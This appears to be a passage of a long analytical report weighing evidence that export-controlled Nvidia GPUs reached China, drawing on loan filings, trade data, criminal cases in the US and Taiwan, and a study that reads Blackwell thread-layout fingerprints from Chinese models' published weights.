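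Bloomberg identified both the first buyer of these machines and the place where they ended up. It learned of the sale to Aperia from a person familiar with the purchase and of the location from Chinese government filings, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner's Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026). Bloomberg did not say how the Shanghai company acquired the servers or whether Alice Huang took part. Sellers could lawfully send the H800 to China until the rules changed in late 2023, but they have never been allowed to send Blackwell chips there. An H800 in Shanghai is therefore suspicious only if it left Singapore after the change, while a Blackwell chip there is suspicious whenever it left.

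The group also bought servers beyond these 193. In May and June 2024, a Longteng subsidiary spent 747 million yuan on "computing servers" for the same complex, enough for about 300 machines at the average value of the pledged ones. The papers do not list models or suppliers, so these servers could be banned, lawful or a mixture.

### What the central bank's registry adds

Reuters reviewed dozens of filings in the central bank's registry and found a larger total. Its report, carried by The Korea Times as *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026), counts up to 764 servers and modules worth $270 million, plus $31 million of networking equipment. Of these, 512 servers appear in five 2024 leasing deals by Century Litong, a Chinese server-rental company and Nvidia "preferred" cloud partner. The other 252 are "AI computing modules" that an associated firm, Wuhu Century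 Longteng, pledged to Ping An Bank in April 2026 for a $70 million loan. The loan papers do not give a location.

Reuters cautions that the records do not establish that the servers contained banned chips, or when and how they entered the country. But one filing describes 128 servers with eight graphics processors each, 1,024 in all, and gives their computing power as "989 PFLOPs". Nvidia rates the H100, H200 and H800 at 989 teraflops each, or 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A thousand of these chips would deliver 989 petaflops, so the filing's figure appears to be one chip's rating multiplied by a round thousand. The H20, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China in 2024, is rated at only 148 teraflops. The servers therefore very probably held H100s, H200s or H800s. If they held H800s that arrived before the late-2023 rules, it is possible that no one broke the law.

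An inventory of the site also lists more than 10,000 of Nvidia's ConnectX-7 network cards. The standard H100 server design gives each GPU its own card, so 10,000 cards could serve about 10,000 GPUs, well over twice as many as the 512 leased servers would hold. This is only weak evidence that the site has more GPUs, since some of the cards may be spares or sit in ordinary servers.

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, appears in the same records because it announced a partnership in 2020 to develop the complex and owns about 10% of the developer. Tencent says it never owned or operated the site and has never had a commercial relationship with Megaspeed. The records don't show that Tencent used these servers.

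The New York Times used the same registry and also identified the hardware. Its reporters read hundreds of pages of filings, which do not name Nvidia and describe the machines only as "AI high-performance servers" or "modules", and checked the serial numbers against records on the Supermicro and Gigabyte websites. They found nearly 400 servers with restricted chips at three companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province. Most held H100s or H200s. Many of the filings date from before December 2025, when President Trump decided to allow H200 sales to China, so that decision cannot account for the machines they list.

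Only 28 of the servers held Blackwell chips. An AI-generated summary at the top of The Straits Times page wrongly gives the figure as 28 *chips*. With eight chips each, 28 servers would hold 224. If the servers in the filings were NVL72 compute trays, which hold four GPUs each, the total would be 112. Either total is several times the 32 that Lava saw, but a small part of the roughly 3,000 chips that the Times found.

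Supermicro told the Times that it does no business with the companies linked to Alice Huang and her family. Gigabyte asked to see the records and said it was looking into them. Both replies are consistent with the findings, because such servers often pass through several middlemen before reaching a user.

| Report | Machines in the papers | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, 13 November | 193 servers | H800 in 22, H100 or H200 in 52, unknown in 119 |
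| Reuters, 25 November | Up to 764 servers and modules | Not named |
| Bloomberg, 27 November | One rack and 33 servers | GB300 in the rack, GB200 in one server, H200 in 32 |
| New York Times, 2 December | Nearly 400 servers | Blackwell in 28, mostly H100 or H200 in the rest |

The rows should not be added together, because they may count some machines more than once. Wuhu Century Longteng appears in both the Reuters and the New York Times reports, and Shanghai Longjie seems to be the Times's Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng. The 252 modules that Reuters found, the 119 Gigabyte servers that Bloomberg could not identify and the 28 Blackwell servers come to 399, close to the Times's "nearly 400". This may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the Times had mostly identified machines that other reporters had already counted.

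Even a single report can count a server twice, because a company that refinances a server creates a second entry for it. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) notes that the declared values cover property under financing arrangements, not necessarily new or separate purchases. The "up to" in Reuters' total presumably allows for this. Read cautiously, the four reports suggest that this group of companies had between several hundred and a thousand restricted or probably restricted servers in China, a few dozen of them Blackwell.

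### Tenders and customs data

Loan papers show only the assets that companies borrow against. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the non-profit C4ADS, draws instead on Chinese government documents, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate registers. These records point to three ways in which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China.

The most direct evidence is of purchases by universities and research institutes, which bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the sellers were companies without credentials for such work. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. The quantities are tiny, but this is some of the firmest evidence on the demand side because the buyer, date and price all come from the Chinese state's own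 records. The chips delivered may differ from those ordered.

Trade data show 50 shipments of restricted GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 on average, which suggests that a typical shipment was about one server. The count excludes GPUs that exporters declared as something vaguer, such as "computer parts", so it probably captures careless exporters and misses more professional ones.

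The remaining pathway is opaque ownership, for which Kondi's example is Megaspeed. The company imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, a period that begins a year before its reported founding. Kondi says its ultimate owners may have ties to China, but this remains an open question. The US licence requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese, so if Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, unlicensed sales to it would have been unlawful even if the chips never left Malaysia or Indonesia.

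The $4.6 billion is the value of one company's imports, mostly or entirely into countries where Nvidia could sell, not the value of smuggled chips. The chips that Kondi traced to China were worth about $15 million, or 0.3% of that sum. The true volume is almost certainly higher, as Kondi argues, because the procurement data cover about six months and the count includes only chips that a document names explicitly. These limits don't show how much higher it is.

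Shipping records from the data company ImportGenius show part of Megaspeed's supply chain. Its Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, and one of the suppliers was Giga Computing, a unit of Gigabyte, according to AsiaOne. Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Nobody has shown that Megaspeed was the Malaysian buyer of the Shanghai rack. It had subsidiaries in Malaysia and at least one other tie to the manufacturer, but Malaysia has many companies that buy servers.

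### The figure of 240,000 chips

On 10 November, Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* reported that Alice Huang had a part in moving 240,000 banned chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s. This is the largest number in the affair and the hardest to verify. The article summarised an investigation by the news outlet The Information into a "labyrinth" of companies around Century Litong, with connections to Megaspeed, and the website did not count the chips itself.

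The two numbers are consistent, since $7.5 billion divided by 240,000 is about $31,000 per chip, a normal price for an H100 or H200. But this is weak confirmation, because The Information may have derived one number from the other.

The headline mentions both $7.5 billion in imports and chips moved into China, but the chips could have been imported without reaching China. Megaspeed's own imports for 2022 to 2025 come to 61% of the $7.5 billion, or about 147,000 chips at the same average price. If the larger total includes Megaspeed's purchases, which seems likely because Megaspeed is part of the network, then well over half of the 240,000 chips went first to Southeast Asia. Some may have gone on to China, and others may still be in Southeast Asia, rented to Chinese customers over the internet. Reuters describes Huang's alleged role in diverting billions of dollars' worth of chips "to Chinese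 clients", which would cover both cases.

The documents that place hardware in China cover only a small part of the 240,000 chips. Even if all 764 of Reuters' servers and modules were in China and held eight restricted chips each, they would contain about 6,100 chips, or 2.5% of the total. The other 97.5% could be in China without appearing in a loan file, since a company with cash doesn't need to pledge its servers. The gap therefore does not refute the claim, but nobody has published documents that support it near that scale. For now, the 240,000 is best treated as an estimate of what a group of companies bought, not a count of chips in China.

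Jensen Huang told Congress in December that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. That could be true even if customers Nvidia did not suspect diverted large numbers of chips to Shanghai.

### Paper against scan

The records for the GB300 rack show which company treated the machine as its own, who manufactured it, and roughly when it arrived. The rack left Gigabyte in late 2025 and was security for a loan by November 2026, so it must have reached Shanghai in between, when no exporter could have expected a licence. Lava could not establish any of these facts for its 32 chips, for which it had only an address on the network of a company with hundreds of data centres.

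In one of the 2024 deals, an arm of AVIC, the state aviation and defence group, financed 128 servers and leased them to Century Litong. In a lease like that, the financier may be the legal owner while another company runs the machines and a third rents them. A reporter who relies only on the first name in the file can blame the wrong company, as can a researcher who relies only on an internet address.

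The arrival date is often less clear than it is for the rack, because a registration shows only that a machine had arrived by a certain day. In April 2024, Reuters found that Chinese buyers had obtained restricted chips in Gigabyte, Dell and Supermicro servers from local resellers, but it could not establish whether the resellers had acquired the stock before the rules tightened.

Papers can also be false. The lender makes the entry in the central bank's registry and is responsible for its accuracy, and registry staff do not inspect the server. Chinese lenders are familiar with this risk because in 2014 banks discovered that a trader at the port of Qingdao had pledged the same stocks of metal several times. A borrower could do the same with servers using only a list of genuine serial numbers copied from other machines, because checking numbers on a manufacturer's website detects only invented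 ones.

An entry that was accurate when the lender made it can be out of date a year later, because the borrower may have repaid the loan, sold the server or moved it to another province. A serial number identifies the server as it left the factory, and someone may since have removed the GPUs, its most valuable part. Lava's method is better on this point, because a GPU that reports its temperature is switched on at that moment.

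Most smuggled chips probably never appear in such records. The registry covers companies that borrow, and investigators usually search it by company name, so they find the hardware of companies they already suspect. As a result, much of this evidence concerns one circle of firms, and it cannot show whether that circle accounts for most of the trade or a small part of it. If China Telecom or one of its tenants paid cash for the four servers that Lava saw, no lender had a reason to record their serial numbers.

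## Criminal cases in the United States and Taiwan

Prosecutors can get evidence that reporters and network scanners cannot, by seizing phones, obtaining bank records and offering an accomplice a lighter sentence for testifying. In 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan traced a batch of B300s, the chip model that Lava found on China Telecom's network, from the original order to buyers in China.

### The B300 servers from Taiwan

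On 24 August prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, charged eight people over the exports and a ninth with siphoning money from a distributor involved in them, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. The accused include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan unit and two employees of the server maker Supermicro. AFP (2026) reports that they also include one employee each from two Taiwanese companies, Albatron Technology and Chief Telecom.

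Prosecutors say that the group ordered 130 B300 servers from Supermicro and used false papers to claim that the machines would stay in a rented facility in Taiwan. Seventy-four of the servers went to customers in China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly and eight through Japan and Hong Kong, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). The group meant to send the other 56 to a company in Japan, but Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped the servers.

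If each server held the usual eight chips, 592 B300s reached China and 448 stayed in Taiwan. The 592 have about as much computing power as 1,360 H100s.

Company staff are supposed to visit any buyer of more than eight such servers, according to the prosecutors' document quoted by AP. An order for 130 was far above that threshold, which may be why the group needed help from employees. Prosecutors call the Nvidia manager, identified only by the surname Chang, the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips. Supermicro told AP that its cooperation with the authorities had led to the arrest of its two employees, who no longer work there.

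The prosecutors' timeline begins in February 2025, and they put the proceeds at $21.2 million, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). That is about $286,000 for each of the 74 servers. A B300 server costs considerably more than that even when sold legally, so the figure is probably the group's profit rather than its revenue.

Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong* (2026) reports that in May investigators searched 12 locations, seized 50 servers along with phones, account books and luxury cars, and asked a court to detain three suspects. By August several suspects were in custody and one was still at large, according to TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia Manager Among Nine Indicted Over China Chip Sales*. AP reports that prosecutors want the maximum of five years in prison for four defendants, while AFP reports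 terms of up to five years for seven. Both could be right if prosecutors want shorter terms for the other three.

No public information connects these servers to the 32 chips on China Telecom's network, and the prosecutors did not name a Chinese end customer in their statement. Chief Telecom is a Taiwanese data-centre company and has no connection to China Telecom in this case.

The 74 servers probably arrived in China between the second half of 2025, when B300 servers began to reach customers, and May 2026, when investigators broke up the group. Lava ran its known scans from March to May 2026, so the four servers it found could easily have come from this batch, but they could equally have come from a supplier that no one has caught. Tracing Lava's GPU identifiers through Supermicro's records would settle the question, though nobody appears to have done so publicly.

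Even without a link, the case makes Lava's finding easier to believe. B300s are much more common outside China, which was one reason to suspect a relay from abroad. If the prosecutors are right, a single group delivered more than 18 times as many B300s to China as Lava saw, so four servers in a Chinese data centre would not be unusual.

### The Supermicro case in New York

The largest American case also involves Supermicro insiders. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. (Steven Chang is not the Nvidia manager in the Keelung case.) The U.S. Department of Justice's press release about the case, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*,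 gives the prosecutors' account but does not name Supermicro. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), Supermicro confirmed its connection to the three men and noted that it is not a defendant.

Prosecutors allege that the men got a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Many of the servers were shipped from the United States to Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. When Supermicro's compliance staff came to audit the purchases in August 2025, they found a warehouse full of dummies, non-working copies of servers that had already left. The group later set up some of the same dummies for an inspection by the US Commerce Department, and security cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing them.

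The $2.5 billion that news reports usually cite for this smuggling case is the value of everything Company-1 bought from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of those purchases went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The total sent to China is presumably higher, since they also say "massive quantities" went there, but the press release doesn't give that total.

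Company-1's purchases of $510 million in about three weeks were roughly seven times its average of about $24 million a week over the two years. Liaw's messages suggest that the pace rose to beat a deadline. Prosecutors quote him offering to ship 512 B200s by February and adding, "Let us run fast before May 13!", according to Fortune (2026). He was probably referring to a Biden-era rule, due to take effect in mid-May 2025, that would have required export licences for much of Southeast Asia. The Trump administration dropped the rule just before it was due to start.

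Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to a court filing of 9 October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the court had moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

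On 8 December prosecutors added a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and for the first time named Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose purchases reporters had been tracing (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Shao runs a Chinese electronics company. Attorney General Todd Blanche said Shao had used his companies "as a front" to hide that his server orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China (*CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips*, 2026).

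This goes further than the loan papers, which did not show that Megaspeed had sent any servers to China. If Shao's companies placed the orders, that could also explain how Supermicro's machines reached firms that Supermicro says it does no business with.

### Smaller and older American cases

In November 2025 federal agents arrested four men in Florida, Alabama and California: Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen. Two are US citizens and two are Chinese nationals, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. According to *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025), Ho and Li are accused of buying GPUs for customers in China through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company they ran that never handled any real estate, and Raymond allegedly supplied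 chips through his electronics company in Alabama.

The group sent 400 A100s, an Nvidia chip two generations older than Blackwell, to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise machines with H100s and one of 50 separate H200s. According to prosecutors, transfers from China to pay for the scheme totaled about $3.9 million. The export and money-laundering counts each carry up to 20 years in prison.

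A month later, the Justice Department announced a case in Texas in which a businessman named Hsu had already signed a plea agreement, CyberScoop reported. He and his company had exported or tried to export H100s and H200s that prosecutors valued at $160 million or more.

Two 2026 cases concern much earlier sales. In March, prosecutors charged three people over servers that were probably also made by Supermicro. Prosecutors had blacked out the seller's name on a December 2023 purchase order, but CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* identified the maker from the model number. On 1 October, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the California reseller EarthMade Computer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China.

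Lui allegedly bought the servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them through Malaysia and Singapore with false papers about who would use them. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that, according to the indictment, EarthMade received more than $176 million in ten months from two Malaysian shipping companies, although shipping companies normally carry servers for customers and have little use for them themselves. The indictment also describes an order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each, a normal price for an eight-GPU machine of the H100 generation.

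### What prosecutors must prove

For a conviction under the Export Control Reform Act, American prosecutors have to show that:

- the goods needed a licence for the country they were really going to;
- nobody had obtained one;
- the defendant exported the goods, caused someone else to, or agreed with others to do so;
- the defendant acted wilfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful.

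Prosecutors can usually prove the licence points easily from the chip's model number and the Commerce Department's files. They do not have to show that a chip arrived in China. Most of these defendants are charged with conspiracy, and the core of that offence is an agreement to break the law, so both the Florida shipments that agents stopped and those that got through can support a charge.

Most of the argument at trial is likely to be about what the defendant knew. The Commerce Department can fine a company in a civil case without proving intent, but to convict in a criminal case, a jury has to find beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully. The defendant need not have known which regulation applied, but an honest belief that a fake customer was genuine is a defence.

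This is why prosecutors quote so many private messages. In one exchange that Fortune describes, an executive sent Liaw a news story about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw reassured him and kept asking about orders. In August 2025, a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of further arrests, and Liaw replied with a row of sobbing emojis.

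These messages are good evidence that Liaw knew such exports were a crime, but weaker evidence that he knew where Company-1's servers were going, since an honest salesman with customers in Southeast Asia might also worry about such news. Prosecutors say they have more direct evidence in encrypted messages where the group discussed delivery addresses in China. If prosecutors have described those messages accurately and Liaw took part in them, it is hard to see how he could have believed Company-1 was the end user.

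The charge of conspiring to defraud the United States is easier to prove in one respect, because prosecutors don't have to show where the real servers were. The charge covers deceiving a government agency in its work, which includes setting up fake servers for a Commerce Department inspector.

A company can be guilty of a crime through its employees if they acted within their jobs and partly for its benefit, so prosecutors could have charged Supermicro but chose to leave it out of the indictment. They say its compliance staff were deceived. But the company made the sales, and the subpoena suggests that investigators were still looking into it.

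According to AFP, the Keelung prosecutors said that breaching the American restrictions is not in itself a crime in Taiwan. They charged the eight with document forgery and breach of trust. The court therefore has to decide whether the documents were false and whether employees betrayed their employers' interests. It could convict without determining where every server went, and an acquittal would not mean that the B300s had stayed in Taiwan.

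### Accusations, pleas and verdicts

An American indictment means a grand jury, which normally hears only the prosecution's side, found probable cause. Prosecutors rarely bring a large case without supporting documents, and their figures often come from invoices and bank records. But the defence has not yet had a chance to challenge those figures, and prosecutors have an interest in presenting large figures.

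A guilty plea is much stronger evidence than an indictment, because the defendant admits the offence in court and the judge must find a factual basis for it. Sun's plea makes it very hard to argue that the scheme never existed. It does not establish Liaw's role, though, and jurors are not allowed to treat one defendant's plea as proof of another's guilt. Sun could testify at the trial, but the defence would surely tell the jury that he has an incentive to seek a shorter sentence. A plea also covers only what the defendant admits, which may be less than the indictment alleged.

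A conviction at trial is the best evidence that a crime took place, but not necessarily better evidence of how much was smuggled. Jurors in a conspiracy case decide whether the defendants agreed to export servers unlawfully. They could convict Liaw without agreeing on whether $510 million or $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. The judge considers the amount at sentencing, generally under a lower standard of proof.

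The 56 servers that never left Taiwan are physical evidence that the group obtained B300s in quantity. Anyone with access can count them and read the model numbers. The figure of 74 depends on shipping papers, messages and witness accounts, which no court has yet tested.

### What the cases can say about scale

If the allegations are true, the cases give a minimum for the number of GPUs smuggled to China. Lui's price works out at about $35,000 per GPU, assuming eight in each server, and Blackwell servers cost perhaps $60,000 per GPU. At those prices, the $510 million in the New York case would buy between 8,500 and 14,500 chips, and Lui's $300 million about 8,500. Adding the 400 A100s from Florida and the 592 B300s from Taiwan brings the total to roughly 18,000 to 24,000 GPUs. This excludes the Texas case because its value includes attempted exports. If everything Company-1 bought went to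 China, the total rises to between 51,000 and 81,000.

Adding these amounts to those from trade and loan records could count some servers twice. Prosecutors now say that some of the New York servers were for Megaspeed, so the same machines may also appear in its import data or in the Shanghai loan files.

The number of cases is a worse measure of smuggling than the quantities involved. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counted four federal cases since 2025. Two days later, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counted five. Both counts give a case involving 400 old chips the same weight as one involving $2.5 billion of servers. Adding Shao and Megaspeed to the New York case did not change the number of cases.

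The number of cases also depends on how many investigators are looking for smuggling. Dennis describes the agency that polices the trade as thinly funded. If it hired twice as many investigators, prosecutions would probably rise even if smuggling did not, and a budget cut could make the trade appear to shrink. Cases also lead to other cases, since a defendant who cooperates can name suppliers and customers. American investigators can most easily reach people who live or do business in the United States, so they may never learn of a dealer who buys servers in one Asian country and sells them in another.

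Taiwanese customs caught 56 of the 130 servers in the Keelung case, or 43%, but the interception rate for the whole trade must be lower, possibly far lower. The Keelung case exists partly because someone noticed something wrong. Groups that nobody has noticed have had none of their shipments stopped, and they don't appear in court files.

Prosecutions also lag behind the trade:

| Case | When the goods moved | When charges became public | Delay |
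|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | October 2024 to January 2025 | November 2025 | 10 to 13 months |
| New York (Liaw) | Late April to mid-May 2025, for the $510 million | March 2026 | 10 months |
| Second March case | After a purchase order of December 2023 | March 2026 | Up to 27 months |
| California (Lui) | 2023 and 2024 | October 2026 | At least 21 months |
| Taiwan | Probably mid-2025 to May 2026 | August 2026 | 3 months to about a year |

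The American delays range from ten months to more than two years. B300 servers have been on the market only since the second half of 2025, so most American cases about them, if there are any, would become public between mid-2026 and early 2028. The delay alone would explain why the American cases so far mainly concern older chips, so these cases are very weak evidence of how many B300s have reached China. If the four servers on China Telecom's network are in China, whoever supplied them may already be under investigation or may never be investigated.

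## Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models

Scans, loan papers and indictments can show that chips reached a network or a buyer, but they rarely show how the chips were used. The best evidence of use comes from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published on 12 November 2026. DePue found signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), MiniMax and Ant Group had used Blackwell chips to create six recent models. All four companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, so DePue could work entirely from files that anyone can download.

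### How a chip leaves a mark

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. Developers set the starting weights to numbers that look random but that a program calculates from a single number, the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence.

A GPU splits this job among many threads, which are small tasks that run in parallel. PyTorch, the most common software for training AI models, uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do the calculating. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, lists the totals:

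| Chips | SMs | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (server version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Each thread has its own list of random numbers and fills one new position in each round. With *T* threads, counting from zero, thread 0 fills positions 0, *T*, 2*T* and so on.

An H200 has 270,336 threads, so position 300,000, for example, falls in the second round and gets the second number from thread 29,664. On a B300, the same position falls in the first round and gets the first number from thread 300,000. The two values are unrelated, even though the seed is the same. The first 270,336 positions get the same values on all the chips in the table, but they make up less than 0.03% of a matrix of a billion weights.

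Anyone who knows enough of a model's starting values can therefore work out how many threads produced them. Training overwrites most, but not all, of these values. A language model's vocabulary usually has spare entries for symbols that never occur in the training data, so the data doesn't change their weights. Many labs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step, but it scales all the spare entries' weights by the same factor, so their pattern stays intact.

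*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) independently supports this part of the method. In one instance, 833 weights that training had left alone were enough to identify the seed uniquely. The paper also describes how an AI model, Astra, reversed the effect of weight decay, which had shrunk the untouched weights by about 0.02% over 392 training steps. The random number generator in that work could be solved like a set of simultaneous equations. PyTorch's generator for GPUs, Philox, cannot, so DePue had to find the seeds by trial and error.

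### The search and its checks

DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout to find the one that best reproduced the pattern in each model's weights. With so many attempts, some combinations will match fairly well by luck. Statisticians measure the strength of a match in sigmas, or standard deviations from the average expected by chance. The best of *N* chance matches should reach roughly √(2 ln *N*) sigma, which is 7.7 for 6 trillion. Unemployment Labs puts this figure at about 8. The strongest evidence for each of the six models is between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test in the study reaches 20.

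Such high values are possible because even a weak correlation becomes statistically significant over enough weights. A correlation of only 0.05 between the published weights and their starting values would give about 50 sigma over a million weights. DePue also tested each winning combination on weights not used in the search.

The sigmas rule out luck but not systematic mistakes, such as misidentifying another chip that produces the same layout. Testing the method on models whose hardware is known is a better check for those. Developers had disclosed the hardware for 24 of the models in the study, and the method's results matched the disclosures every time. This is a good result, but the sample is small. A method that was wrong 12% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 24 right. One of these models was Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra. Its technical report names the GB200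 for one phase of training, and the method found 152 SMs.

DePue then ran PyTorch on real chips. SecurityLab's *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (2026), a Russian account of the study, reports that a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting weights with a correlation above 0.99. Of these 461 rows, 445 matched to the last bit. An H100 reproduced none of the selected rows. For Kimi K3, a GB200 reproduced all 13 rows that had survived training.

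| Model | Released in 2026 | Matching chips | Tested on a real chip | GPUs needed for training, best estimate (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April | B200 or B300 | Yes | 1,000–1,500 (250–4,500) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April | GB200 or GB300 | No | 2,000–2,500 (750–6,000) |
| MiniMax-M3 | June | B200 or B300 | No | 500–600 (200–2,000) |
| Kimi K3 | July | GB200 or GB300 | Yes | 2,000–3,000 (1,000–8,000) |
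| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | October | GB200 or GB300 | No | 1,100–1,650 (400–6,500) |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | November | GB200 or GB300 | No | No separate estimate |

Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be a further-trained version of it, so the six models probably represent five large training runs. The method cannot tell a B200 from a B300, so the B300 test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash does not show that DeepSeek had the same model of chip that Lava found.

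Earlier models from all four companies match Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. So do the newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun. A Hopper match could come from an H800 that arrived before the late-2023 rules or, in principle, from a licensed H200, so it is not evidence of smuggling. DePue found no Nvidia pattern in LongCat-2.0, which the delivery company Meituan says it trained on specialised AI chips. These results make the Blackwell matches more credible, because a method that found Blackwell everywhere would not have produced them.

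### Rounding and the AMD alternative

One other chip, the MI300X from Nvidia's American rival AMD, is known to produce the same layouts. It has 304 processing units, and users can restrict it to 148 or 152. According to Owen, the researchers confirmed that an MI300X restricted this way reproduces both Blackwell patterns. They think it very unlikely that a lab would configure a whole cluster so oddly. That argument is stronger for 148 than for 152, which is exactly half of the chip's units. The MI300X also needs a licence for China, so its use there would raise the same legal question.

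To tell the two makers apart, the researchers used rounding. Computers store each number with a fixed number of digits and round whatever does not fit. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can therefore represent only even numbers. Suppose a chip has to add 256, 1 and 1:

- If it starts with 256 + 1, the exact answer is 257, which the format cannot hold. The chip rounds it to 256. Adding the other 1 gives 256 again.
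- If it starts with 1 + 1, it gets 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, which the format can hold.

Both chips have followed the rules, but their answers differ. Chips can also differ when they approximate functions such as logarithms, which software needs to turn evenly spread random numbers into the bell-shaped distribution that many models start from. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the researchers found 377 starting values for which Nvidia and AMD chips give different results. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The same test was inconclusive for the other five models.

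An outsider can recompute a model's starting values much more easily than its training, which involves vastly more arithmetic. Rounding during training could also help identify the chips, but checking it in a finished model would mean repeating the training with the lab's own data and code, on thousands of chips. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* notes that two models trained on different types of GPU can end up with different weights even if the seed and the order of the data are the same. The differences can also be regular enough to identify a machine. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* discusses how they might help inspectors, and reports tests of models in dozens of hardware and software setups, nearly all of which gave exactly repeatable results.

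The number format of a published model is even weaker evidence that it was made with Blackwell chips. Blackwell was the first Nvidia generation to do 4-bit floating-point arithmetic natively (some older chips could do 4-bit arithmetic only on whole numbers), but software can convert a model's weights to a 4-bit floating-point format on older chips too. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on H100s and released them in a 4-bit format in 2025.

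Software could also imitate the thread layout, because any computer can calculate where a B300 would have put each value. But a Chinese lab would have no obvious reason to do this, since a false Blackwell pattern could only cause it trouble with the US government.

### From starting a model to training it

Setting a model's starting weights takes a small fraction of the time needed to train it, so a lab with a few Blackwell chips could in principle create the weights on them and then train the model on Hopper or Huawei chips. Unemployment Labs acknowledges this and says the pattern is evidence of Blackwell training but does not prove it. DePue was less careful on X, claiming "conclusive forensic evidence" that the labs had built their newest models on Blackwell, according to PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026). The Polish magazine called the evidence circumstantial.

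Blackwell training is still the most natural explanation. A training program normally creates the initial weights on the same chips that then adjust them. To train on different chips, a lab would have to save the untrained weights and move them, which is easy but usually pointless. Four companies are also unlikely to have all done this within seven months, each time creating the weights on more advanced chips than the ones they trained on.

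However, labs sometimes use different chips for different parts of a model. Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code six weeks before K3, using weights from its Hopper period. A small part of the model has a pattern that matches a B200 or B300. Moonshot probably added that part later on newer machines, so a Blackwell pattern in one part of a model doesn't show that the whole model was made on Blackwell chips.

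The table's cluster-size estimates assume that each lab trained its model on the type of chip that created it. DePue multiplied the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) by the number of training tokens, then by six, to get the total number of operations. Dividing this total by a chip's realistic speed and the length of the run gives the number of chips.

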